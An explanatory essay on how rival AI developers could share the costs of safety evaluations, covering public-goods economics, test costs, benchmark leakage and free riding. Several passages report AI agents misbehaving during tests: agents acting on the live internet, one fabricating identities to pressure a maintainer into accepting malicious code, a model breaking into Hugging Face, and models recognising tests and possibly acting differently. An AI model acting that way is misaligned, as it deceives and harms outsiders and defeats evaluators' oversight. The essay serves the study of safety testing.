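# Sharing the cost of AI safety evaluations among competing developers

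## What would rival developers share, and is it a public good?

Cost sharing in AI safety testing is an arrangement in which competing AI companies jointly pay to find out whether their models are dangerous. The companies concerned are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Each tests its own models before release, and many of the tests look for the same things, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers could share the cost of the tests, a common record of what has gone wrong, and the people and machines that attack a model to find its weak points. Whether they will do so depends in large part on what kind of economic good each of these is.

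### Tests, incident reports and attacks

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, behaves badly or has safeguards that someone can bypass. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one on seven models. It set a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks for AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own over many steps. AISI ran the exercise 122 times, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). An evaluation suite is the reusable part of such an exercise: the questions or tasks, the scoring rules and the software.

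The same exercise went wrong in 10 of its 122 runs, when agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and noted that its own staff had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' protective filters, conditions that ordinary users do not get. It published the episode so that others could learn from it. An incident database collects reports like this one, covering harms, near misses or vulnerabilities, for the same purpose.

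In red teaming, people or AI systems deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm under test conditions. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, describes it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". The trade association techUK notes in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* that AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, for every system they have tested. Red-teaming capacity consists of the skilled people, computing power and model access needed for such attempts.

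Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, disclosure of incidents and pooled computing power among the ways developers could collaborate directly. Felstead also cites a 2025 pilot in which two rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI, tested each other's models.

### Rivalry, exclusion and free riding

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. *Public Goods*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces non-rivalry to Paul Samuelson's work of 1954 and excludability to Richard Musgrave's of 1959. Rice is both rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. National defence is neither, which makes it a public good. Protecting one resident leaves no less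 protection for a neighbour, and the army cannot leave out the house of someone who has not paid. A club good is excludable but not rival, like a film in a half-empty cinema.

CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, treats rivalry and excludability as matters of degree. A road, which the chapter calls a congestible good, is non-rival when it is empty and partly rival when traffic is heavy. Exclusion depends on law and technology, so a good can change class when the technology for excluding people improves.

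Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while paying less than one would if payment were required to get it. A developer that downloads a test suite after its competitors have paid for it is free riding. If every developer waits for the others to pay, no suite gets built, but the incentive is the same, and the encyclopedia's entry on *The Free Rider Problem* treats both outcomes as forms of one problem. The entry also quotes David Hume, who observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project fails without him, but a thousand neighbours cannot. Frontier developers are few enough to resemble the two neighbours, which makes agreement possible but not necessarily likely. Economic models predict that separate voluntary payments will add up to too little.

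A cost-sharing mechanism is a set of rules for deciding whether a group provides a shared good, who pays and how much. The cost allocation rule is the part that divides a known bill among the users.

### Classifying what developers would share

Only some of what developers might share is a public good. The two parts of an evaluation suite have to be classified separately, because the suite as a whole does not fit any class of good.

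| What developers would share | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner keep non-payers out? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software and methods | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| Unpublished test questions and tasks | Not at once, but exposure wears them out | Yes | Club good, congestible |
| Incident database | No, and it improves with each contributor | Yes, unless the keeper publishes it | Club or public good, by choice |
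| Red-teaming capacity | Yes | Yes | Private good with high fixed costs |

The software in a suite costs nothing to copy. AISI took two years to build its own and now offers it as open-source code, which other organisations can adopt in parts or use as the plan for a whole testing platform. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) argues that tools like these spread widely without losing value, though someone must still maintain them.

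Test questions do lose value. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the power of a single question to tell the best models apart as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the capability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't distinguish between them. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures exposure, which is how predictable the question has become because it appeared in training data, close variants are in circulation, or developers tuned their models to the test. At z = 0.5 a question has half the power it had when fresh, and at z = 1 it has none. Models will outgrow any fixed set of questions whether or not developers share them, but each additional company that holds the questions is likely to raise z for all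 the others.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how often developers train on benchmarks. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, suggested in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that when every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. But a benchmark that has become too easy would produce the same scores.

Shutting people out of a non-rival good is normally wasteful, because one more user leaves no less for anyone else. CORE Econ notes that exclusion can restore efficiency once a good becomes congested, and a pool of test questions is a good of this kind. But keeping out non-members, as a golf club does, gives test questions little protection, because the companies most able to spoil them are the paying members, who train frontier models. Esposito and Zhang favour keeping live questions secret and publishing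 everything about the procedure, including who governs the test, how question-writers are recruited, and how the questions are checked for leaks. A custodian independent of the developers could then run the tests and return only the results. Some leakage would remain, because a test that runs on a developer's own servers exposes the questions to that developer.

A suite is therefore more like a subscription than a single purchase, and its price may rise. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write one that the best models fail. Their evidence is pay data from micro1, a company that recruits such experts, where the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter. This supports the idea that expertise is scarce, but it measures wages, not the cost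 of a finished test. Security testing offers a more direct price. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular hacking benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. One frontier developer dismissed the concern and said its model could find new flaws by itself. If that is right, AI may hold down the cost of hard questions in some fields, but the developer's own model would be writing the test.

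Developers also do not yet mean the same thing by a test, which is a more basic obstacle to a common suite. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own non-profit body, concedes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that current evaluations "differ substantially in their methods, purpose, and terminology".

Unlike a question pool, an incident database improves with wider use. If five developers each contribute ten reports, each gains access to forty more, and a sixth who contributes ten adds to everyone's supply without taking anything from them. But filing a report can hurt the company that files it. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, so publishing its own failure was uncomfortable but consistent with its job. A company that published the same account would be giving material to plaintiffs, regulators and its competitors' sales staff.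 Each developer would therefore be most comfortable reading the other forty reports and sending none. A membership fee does not prevent this kind of free riding, because every member can pay in full without filing a report.

Two incidents that same month show the need for such a record. On 24 July 2026, Axios reported that a week earlier OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a safety test. The next day, the agents in AISI's exercise began their own unsanctioned activity. A fuller account of the earlier break-in might not have prevented this, since AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) places its incident among several across the sector, in differing circumstances. But the news coverage did not prevent it, and testers need more detail than a headline gives to change a network setting.

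Red-teaming capacity is strictly a private good. Specialists who spend this week on one company's model cannot spend it on another's, and Blomquist and colleagues class both talent and computing power as rival and excludable. Outside testers already have limited access. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks, and researchers often share a single connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limit. Developers could buy this capacity by the day in an ordinary market, without a free-rider problem.

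The argument for sharing a test facility rests on economies of scale. A secure test environment, monitoring software and a standing team cost much the same whether they serve two models a year or twenty. If that fixed cost is F and each test adds v, then n tests cost F/n + v apiece, which falls as n rises. AISI's experience gives some idea of F. After the July incident it paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, and several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, worked on network controls and live monitoring until the end of September before most evaluation work resumed. Five developers with separate facilities would each have to do something similar. Sharing saves less if they all want the facility in the same week, as they may when rival launches fall close together, and a place in the queue then becomes commercially valuable. The testers' findings can be shared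 without a queue, because every developer can check its own model against a newly discovered way round a model's safeguards.

### Industry benefit and public benefit

Developers gain from shared evaluation because they avoid each paying for the same test, catch faults before customers do, and lower the chance that a disaster at one company brings new restrictions on all of them. But a company known for testing well would lose some of that distinction if every rival had the same evaluation suite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which the campaigning non-profit grades companies on safety, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment partly because its evaluation suite was broader.

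The public gains too, and most of that gain doesn't appear in any developer's accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that tests by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Those fixes also benefit people who never use the products.

An amount of evaluation that suits every developer can still be too small for society if developers don't count the benefit to everyone else. In an invented example, developers can jointly buy a small suite for $20 million that is worth $40 million to them, or a large one for $50 million that is worth $55 million to them. They gain $20 million from the small suite and $5 million from the large one, so they all choose the small one, with the bill divided fairly and nobody free riding. Everyone else gains $30 million from the small suite and $90 million from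 the large one. The net gain to society is therefore $50 million from the small suite and $95 million from the large one, so the developers' reasonable choice costs society $45 million.

Esposito and Zhang state the general case, in which a private producer of tests captures only a fraction α of their value to society and stops spending when α times the value of a further improvement equals its cost. A consortium would capture more than a single company because it counts the gains of all its members, but its α stays below one as long as the public is outside it. The shortfall in spending follows directly from assuming that α is below one. Its size is unknown, and Esposito and Zhang list the true value of α among their open questions. Laws that make developers pay for the harm their models cause would raise α. The tests may also benefit the public less than they appear to. Blomquist and colleagues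 warn that some safety work also advances capabilities, and a good test could do this by showing a developer where its model is weak. Still, an agreement that ended free riding among developers would not narrow the gap between their interest and the public's. Closing that gap requires money or compulsion from outside the industry.

Anyone designing a cost-sharing arrangement must decide what the money will buy, because software, secret questions, incident reports and specialists' time call for different terms. They must also decide who pays, and whether governments and the businesses that deploy AI should join the developers. How much the contributors spend depends on whose benefit they take into account. Someone must control what the money produces, which is awkward when the companies paying are also being tested. Someone must also decide who may use it, including small developers that cannot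 afford a share and rivals that refuse to pay.

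## How much would shared evaluations save, and what would be lost?

A shared evaluation suite saves money on work that every developer would otherwise do separately, but not on work that each new model requires. The one-off costs include threat modelling (working out who might misuse a model and where they would need its help), writing and checking the tasks, and paying people to attempt them to set a human baseline. Some suites also need a trial of whether a model helps novices. The recurring costs are computing power, the hours of experts who attack the model or read its results, and elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability with suitable tools and prompts.

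### What a suite costs to build

One of the best-documented one-off costs is for a biology trial that the research group Active Site ran in summer 2025. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, puts the cost at $1.9 million and says a team of four worked on the trial for over a year. It also reports costs of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a set of biology test questions, and an estimated $0.4 million for another set, the Virology Capabilities Test.

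The $1.9 million paid for the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The novices then attempted laboratory tasks that model the steps of making a virus. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, but the difference was not significant.

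METR notes that most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is easy. That holds for the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants could switch between models, but the result then describes three companies' models together. A developer that wants a result for its own model needs its own group of participants, and Hong and colleagues had planned for about 75 per group. Five separate trials, each with an AI group and an internet group, would need 750 people. One trial with five AI groups and a shared internet group would need 450, or 40% fewer. Pooled money could also pay for a larger trial. The trial by Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, because so few people finished the tasks.

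Human baselines are also expensive, because METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it, and many attempts fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful baselines from about 460 attempts. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the paper's authors put the spending on baselines alone at over $150,000. Baselines cost more as models improve and the tasks get longer. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, assuming an experienced programmer had the time to do it. METR has mostly estimated the human times for its longest tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks rated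 at eight hours or more have measured times.

The time and money needed to write evaluation tasks may be falling sharply. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites one hand-written coding benchmark that took over 40 hours of expert effort per task, while its own automated process took under two hours. *SecProbe* (2026) reports a model-usage cost of about $0.64 per computer-security task. Automation saves much less in a trial where novices grow cells for eight weeks.

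### What each new model costs

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the price of running nine models once through nine agent benchmarks at about $40,000. A single run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce published research, is about $9,500. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a single run is weak evidence. Running each benchmark eight times would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000. The price also depends heavily on the model. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that one agent benchmark cost $1,265 to run on GPT-4.5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1. These are retail prices, and a developer testing its own model pays only for the computing.

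Staff time adds to the cost. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process for one model. Staff connect the model and adjust its tools on a small set of tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs. Several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. This takes at least one to two weeks, and METR has to repeat it for the next model.

Public figures for red teaming are in hours rather than dollars. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. At an assumed $1 to $2 an hour, that would cost $0.7 million to $1.4 million, but the company gave no dollar figure. For human red teams, *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found time allowances ranging from 30 minutes to two weeks.

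Frontier developers generally don't disclose how much they spend on expert red teamers and threat modelling, or how many staff work on evaluation. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examined 41 model releases and evaluation papers and found that only 13% reported the budget for elicitation. Some support, such as the model access and usage credits that companies give METR, never appears as a payment. The speaker in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year.

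### A worked example

Suppose five developers each have three models to test and need a suite that costs $4 million to build and $1 million per model to run. The figures are invented, but $4 million is of the same order as the cost of one novice trial plus one biology benchmark. Working alone, each developer spends $7 million, or $35 million across all five. If they share one suite, they spend $21 million in total: $4 million to build it, $15 million to run it on all 15 models and $2 million for administration. Together they save $14 million, or 40%, and each developer's saving depends on how they split the bill.

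With N developers, a build cost of B and an administration cost of A, the saving is

(N − 1) × B − A

The running cost does not affect the saving, because the developers pay it whether or not they share. If it rose to $3 million per model, they would still save $14 million, though out of a total of $65 million. The build cost matters much more. If AI cut it to $500,000, sharing would save nothing, because administration would cost as much as building the duplicate suites. Sharing is therefore worth most for human trials, baselines and other work that AI cannot yet do cheaply.

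The example also assumes that all five developers would otherwise build a suite. If only two would, separate suites would cost $14 million in total, and sharing would cost $7 million more. The extra money would pay for tests of nine models that nobody would otherwise have tested, which may be a better reason to share than the saving.

Developers and outsiders could also spend less on running evaluations if they shared results. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model. With detailed published logs, later teams could build on earlier runs. But an auditor who doubts a developer's result has good reason to repeat the test.

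### Shared blind spots

Developers that share an evaluation suite also share its gaps. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and any one suite has a 0.2 probability of missing it. If each developer uses an independent suite, the probability that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If they share a suite, that probability is 0.2. The expected number of models in which the capability is missed is one in both cases (5 × 0.2), but a shared suite misses it either in all five models or in none.

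Using different suites is valuable mainly when developers share what they find. If five developers' models have the same hazard and each suite has a 0.2 chance of missing it, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, with independent suites and only 0.2 with a common one. The common suite is therefore safer if developers keep findings to themselves and a single dangerous release could cause a disaster. But if the developer that finds the hazard warns the other four, they can all look for it, and independent suites fail only when all five miss it.

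Real suites would not be fully independent, because the people who write them read the same research and consult many of the same experts. If five separate suites succeed or fail together half the time and are independent the rest of the time, the chance that all five miss is about 0.1. That is half the risk with a common suite, but about 300 times the risk with fully independent suites.

Researchers have debated a similar problem in hiring and lending, where many firms may judge applicants with one algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each firm and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgments would. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that such uniformity is less harmful than critics suppose. Their defence deals largely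 with fairness to people whom every firm might reject, so it is of limited help in judging the risk that developers who share safety evaluations might all miss the same hazard.

Every developer that reported scores on two popular coding benchmarks relied on the same faulty problems. OpenAI released the first, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. In 59.4% of them, faulty tests or descriptions made the problem extremely hard or impossible to pass. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the replacement's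 tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation. Every developer that had used the benchmarks benefited from these audits, though only one company paid for them.

OpenAI could abandon both benchmarks without asking anyone. A consortium would probably revise its suite more slowly, because members would have to agree on a replacement and new scores would be harder to compare with old ones.

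### Leaked items and training to the test

A common suite also gives every developer the same target. Developers may train a model on material that resembles the test, or test items may leak into the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) presents evidence of both. When researchers slightly changed 89 familiar coding tasks, the success rate of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, which suggests that some of its skill was specific to the originals. In 23% of its attempts in another study, Kimi K3.1 stated grading rules that appeared only in hidden tests, which its predecessor never did.

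The evidence of leaks is clearest for base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the problems in the HumanEval coding benchmark and their reference solutions, although the problems were not in its input. When four models were rescored on 20 benchmarks with every leaked item counted as wrong, ERNIE lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points, so leaks on ERNIE's scale are avoidable. American models have the problem too. OpenAI found in an audit that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some SWE-bench Verified problems or their solutions.

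*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that leaks raised scores fairly evenly across 47 models and seldom changed their order, which is more reassuring for people who only want a ranking. However, a safety decision often depends on whether a score crosses a fixed threshold, and an even rise can push every model across it. The direction of the error depends on the test. A model that has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous biology looks more dangerous than it is, while one that has learned the right responses to a test of its behaviour looks safer than it is.

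Most of this evidence comes from public benchmarks, so it probably overstates what would happen to a suite that members kept secret.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can also spot a test whose questions it has never seen. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of ordinary use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect answers would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three closed families did best.

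Recognition of a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% when it did not. But the suspicion may not have caused the difference, and in one episode the model acted unsafely even though its reasoning included a remark that it was probably in a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

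Models could recognise a shared suite more easily if it has a consistent style and many people write about it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training can make them act more safely without mentioning a test in their reasoning. Separate suites would not solve this, since models recognise many kinds of test, but developers could share the cost of checking how recognisable each suite is. Li and colleagues' software is open and works with any test built on Inspect, an open-source testing framework.

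### Hazardous detail

Biology and hacking test suites contain information that could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a biology benchmark that the organisation was withholding until reviewers had judged whether publishing it would be dangerous. Pooling increases how much of this material each company holds, though not necessarily how many companies hold it, because each would otherwise write its own. If five developers pool all their dangerous tasks and each keeps a copy, a thief who breaks into one of them gets the tasks of all five.

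### How well the remedies work

Secret test items are the obvious protection. An outside custodian can hold them, much as SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a team running its own biology benchmarks on an OpenAI model and comparing the results with earlier models. Secrecy protects against less than it seems to, though. Angulo and colleagues identify five ways in which a model can get a score it has not earned:

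- The test items were in its training data.
- The documents from which the authors wrote the items were in its training data.
- It has to predict an event that had already happened when its training data was collected.
- The items are new but follow a pattern that it has practised.
- It obtains the answers during the test, by searching files or the web or by breaking out of the test environment.

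Keeping the items secret prevents only the first. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that isolating a test from the internet can fail as well.

Restricting an evaluation to private tasks can also make its results less precise. Only 32 of the 170 tasks behind METR's first long-task results were fully private. The author who replied to the *Notes* calculated that using those alone would make the trend's margins of error about 6.9 times as wide, because there are fewer of them and they are too hard for the older models. Even then, METR could not be sure that no contractor had reused a task elsewhere.

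Rotation replaces test items before they stop being useful. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found far fewer signs of leaks in newly generated questions than in existing benchmarks. At *SecProbe*'s prices, 353 new tasks cost about $226, while running them on nine models costs about $5,000, so in some fields the cost of new items is hardly an obstacle. But an AI system that writes all the questions has its own blind spots and may repeat familiar patterns. As a test ages, more of its useful information also comes from its hardest unexposed items, as Esposito and Zhang point out, and those are the most expensive for people to replace. Even so, rotation need not cancel the saving. In the worked example, the developers could build the shared suite four times and still spend $2 million less than they would on separate suites that never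 needed replacing.

A shared core with private additions addresses blind spots more directly. Suppose the five developers share the $4 million suite and each spends another $1 million on private tasks, with running costs unchanged. Suppose also that each set of private tasks has an independent 50% chance of catching a hazard that the core misses.

| Arrangement | Total cost | Chance that all five miss the hazard | Chance that at least one misses it | Expected number of missed models |
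|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent suites | $35 million | 0.00032 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One common suite | $21 million | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Common core plus private additions | $26 million | 0.006 | 0.19 | 0.5 |

On these assumptions the mixed arrangement costs $9 million less than separate suites and halves the expected number of missed models. The reduction in missed models depends on the additions being different from the core and from one another. If each addition caught only a tenth of what the core missed, the chance that all five miss would be about 0.12. Developers would therefore do better to spend the extra money on teams with different methods and ideas of what could go wrong than on more questions like those in the core.

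## Why might each developer pay too little?

A shared evaluation suite can save developers money and still be underfunded, because each developer decides what to pay based on its own benefit, ignoring what its rivals gain. Economists can calculate both the amount that would be best for the group and the amount its members pay when each decides alone.

### Efficient and voluntary spending

Samuelson's 1954 work also showed that a group should keep spending on a public good until the benefits of the last dollar, added up over all its members, come to exactly one dollar. *Public Goods and Private Goods*, a set of lecture notes, explains the condition with two roommates choosing a flat. If one would give up $3 a month for an extra square foot and the other would give up $2, they should take it at any price below $5, although neither would pay $4 for it alone. In symbols, if developer i values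 total spending G at Vᵢ(G), efficient spending satisfies

V₁′(G) + V₂′(G) + … + Vₙ′(G) = 1

where Vᵢ′(G) is the benefit to developer i of one more dollar.

A developer that decides alone stops paying when its own Vᵢ′(G) falls to 1. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) proves that, under weak assumptions, a group whose members all decide this way has exactly one equilibrium, meaning a set of payments where no member wants to change its own payment while the others keep theirs.

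Suppose three developers, A, B and C, use the same evaluation suite. If total spending on the suite is $G million, its value in millions of dollars is 30 ln G to A, 20 ln G to B and 10 ln G to C. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before. One more dollar is worth 30/G dollars to A, 20/G to B and 10/G to C, or 60/G to all three together. Efficient spending is $60 million, because at that level one more dollar is worth exactly one dollar to the three combined.

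If each developer decides alone, A pays until its benefit from another dollar, 30/G, falls to $1, which happens at $30 million. B would have stopped at $20 million and C at $10 million, so neither adds anything. Another dollar would then be worth $2 to the three developers together, but only $1 to A, 67 cents to B and 33 cents to C. They stop at half the efficient amount and forgo a joint gain of 60 ln 2 − 30, or about $11.6 million.

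All three would be better off with an agreement to spend $60 million if they divided the extra $30 million in proportion to the value each places on the suite:

| Developer | Value of spending G | Voluntary payment | Payment under the agreement | Gain from the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 ln G | $30 million | $45 million | $5.8 million |
| B | 20 ln G | $0 | $10 million | $3.9 million |
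| C | 10 ln G | $0 | $5 million | $1.9 million |
| Total | 60 ln G | $30 million | $60 million | $11.6 million |

B and C would refuse to divide the whole $60 million in that proportion, though it may sound fairer, because both would do better to keep using what A buys. B would pay $20 million for an improvement worth $13.9 million to it, and C would pay $10 million for one worth $6.9 million.

The calculation also assumes that each developer knows what the suite is worth to the others. Samuelson warned, in a passage quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". If B's bill depended on how useful B said the suite was, B would understate its usefulness. Removing that incentive requires a specially designed mechanism.

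### Who ends up paying

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that the small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones. Here A receives half the benefit and pays the whole cost. He also pointed out that a group can get a public good without any agreement if one member values it enough to buy it alone. A does, so the three developers have a suite, though it is half the efficient size.

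Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* proves the general result behind the example: when only total effort counts, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. This result assumes that how much money a developer has left does not affect what it will pay for tests. Without that assumption, several developers may pay, but the total still tends to be too low.

A grant from outside the industry may not raise total spending much. If a government gave the suite $5 million, A would cut its payment to $25 million and the total would stay at $30 million. A grant would add to the total only if it exceeded $30 million or paid for something that A would not have bought. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists a similar result among the surprises of the 1986 paper: if a government taxes the givers by fixed amounts and spends the money on the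 public good, they reduce their gifts by the same total.

A developer may also be able to get a rival to pay by deciding first. If A could commit to paying nothing, and B and C then chose at the same time, B would pay $20 million. A would have a smaller suite but be $17.8 million better off than when it paid for everything. Varian shows that when two parties decide in turn, they never provide more in total than when they decide at the same time, and sometimes provide less. The tactic works only if B believes that A won't pay, and B has reason to doubt this, because A would rather pay $30 million than go without a suite.

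The gap also widens with the number of developers. If three developers each value the suite at 20 ln G, efficient spending is $60 million and voluntary spending is $20 million. With six developers, efficient spending doubles to $120 million, but voluntary spending stays at $20 million.

Keeping test questions secret is different, because their safety depends on the least careful developer holding them. Varian calls this the weakest-link case. Identical developers can reach the efficient level of care without an agreement, since extra care by one is useless unless the others match it. If they differ, the developer with the least to gain from each dollar spent on security sets the level for all. A pool of secret questions could therefore leak through C even if A funds it generously.

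### What could change the prediction

Developers deal with one another year after year, which gives them a way to enforce an agreement. Suppose A, B and C renew their $60 million agreement annually, and if anyone stops paying, they all return permanently to voluntary payments. C has the weakest reason to stay. In the year it stops, it saves $5 million and loses $0.9 million because the suite is smaller, a net gain of $4.1 million. In each later year it is $1.9 million worse off than under the agreement, so by the third of those years it has lost more than it gained. C will keep paying as long as it values a dollar next year at 68 cents or more today. An ordinary company values it well above that, but one that expects the AI race to be decided within a year or two might not.

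*Public versus Private Provision of Public Goods* reaches a similar conclusion from a more general model, in which voluntary giving can be efficient when people take the future into account. Repetition does not guarantee efficiency, because the three developers could also go on for years with A paying for everything.

Cheating must also be visible. A missing payment is easy to notice, but if a developer contributes staff time or test questions instead, its partners might need two years to find out that the work was poor. That would double C's gain from cheating, and C's later losses would take more than four years to cancel that gain. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same effect in a model of two firms that can limit how fast they improve their AI. The longer each firm can hide its progress, the harder it is for them to keep limiting it.

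A developer may also get something for itself by contributing. Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, showed that assuming givers care only about the total given has untenable implications. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that under a model with this assumption, the share of people who give to charity falls towards zero as the population grows, which doesn't happen in practice. People evidently have other reasons to give. A company might contribute to train its staff, see results early or have a say in what the tests measure, though the last of these could compromise the tests.

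If every dollar A contributed brought it 40 cents of such private benefit, A would pay $50 million instead of $30 million. That is close to the efficient $60 million if the private benefits are just customers won from B and C. If they are real gains, they raise efficient spending too, to $100 million when B and C would get the same return.

Law and customers can give a company private reasons to test. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that drug companies cut corners on safety relatively rarely because trials are compulsory, companies can be held liable, and doctors and patients prefer proven medicines. It argues that all three pressures were much weaker for AI companies. Such pressures might still lead a developer to favour its own tests over a common suite, unless regulators or courts gave credit for using the common one.

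Developers also share a reputation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, quotes one who expected developers to want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island" (a reference to the 1979 American reactor accident) and the backlash from the public and regulators. Fear of such an event makes a good suite more valuable to every developer, but it does not stop free riding. If it doubled the value of the suite to A, B and C, efficient spending would rise to $120 million and voluntary spending to $60 million, still half the efficient amount.

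Competition can reduce voluntary spending further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies investing heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first. Suppose that A is known for careful testing and that a better shared suite moves some of its customers to B and C. The suite's value to A then falls from 30 ln G to 20 ln G, while its value to B rises to 25 ln G and to C to 15 ln G. The total is still 60 ln G, because B and C gain the sales that A loses, so efficient spending is still $60 million. But voluntary spending falls to $25 million, and B now pays all of it. A would have even less reason to contribute if the money helped a rival release its next model first.

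### When cooperation raises research spending

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin analysed how leaks of knowledge affect research spending in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In their model, two companies first choose how much research to do and then compete for sales. Research lowers a company's production costs, and a fraction β of the reduction spills over to its rival for free. With linear demand, company 1's output rises or falls with

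(2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂

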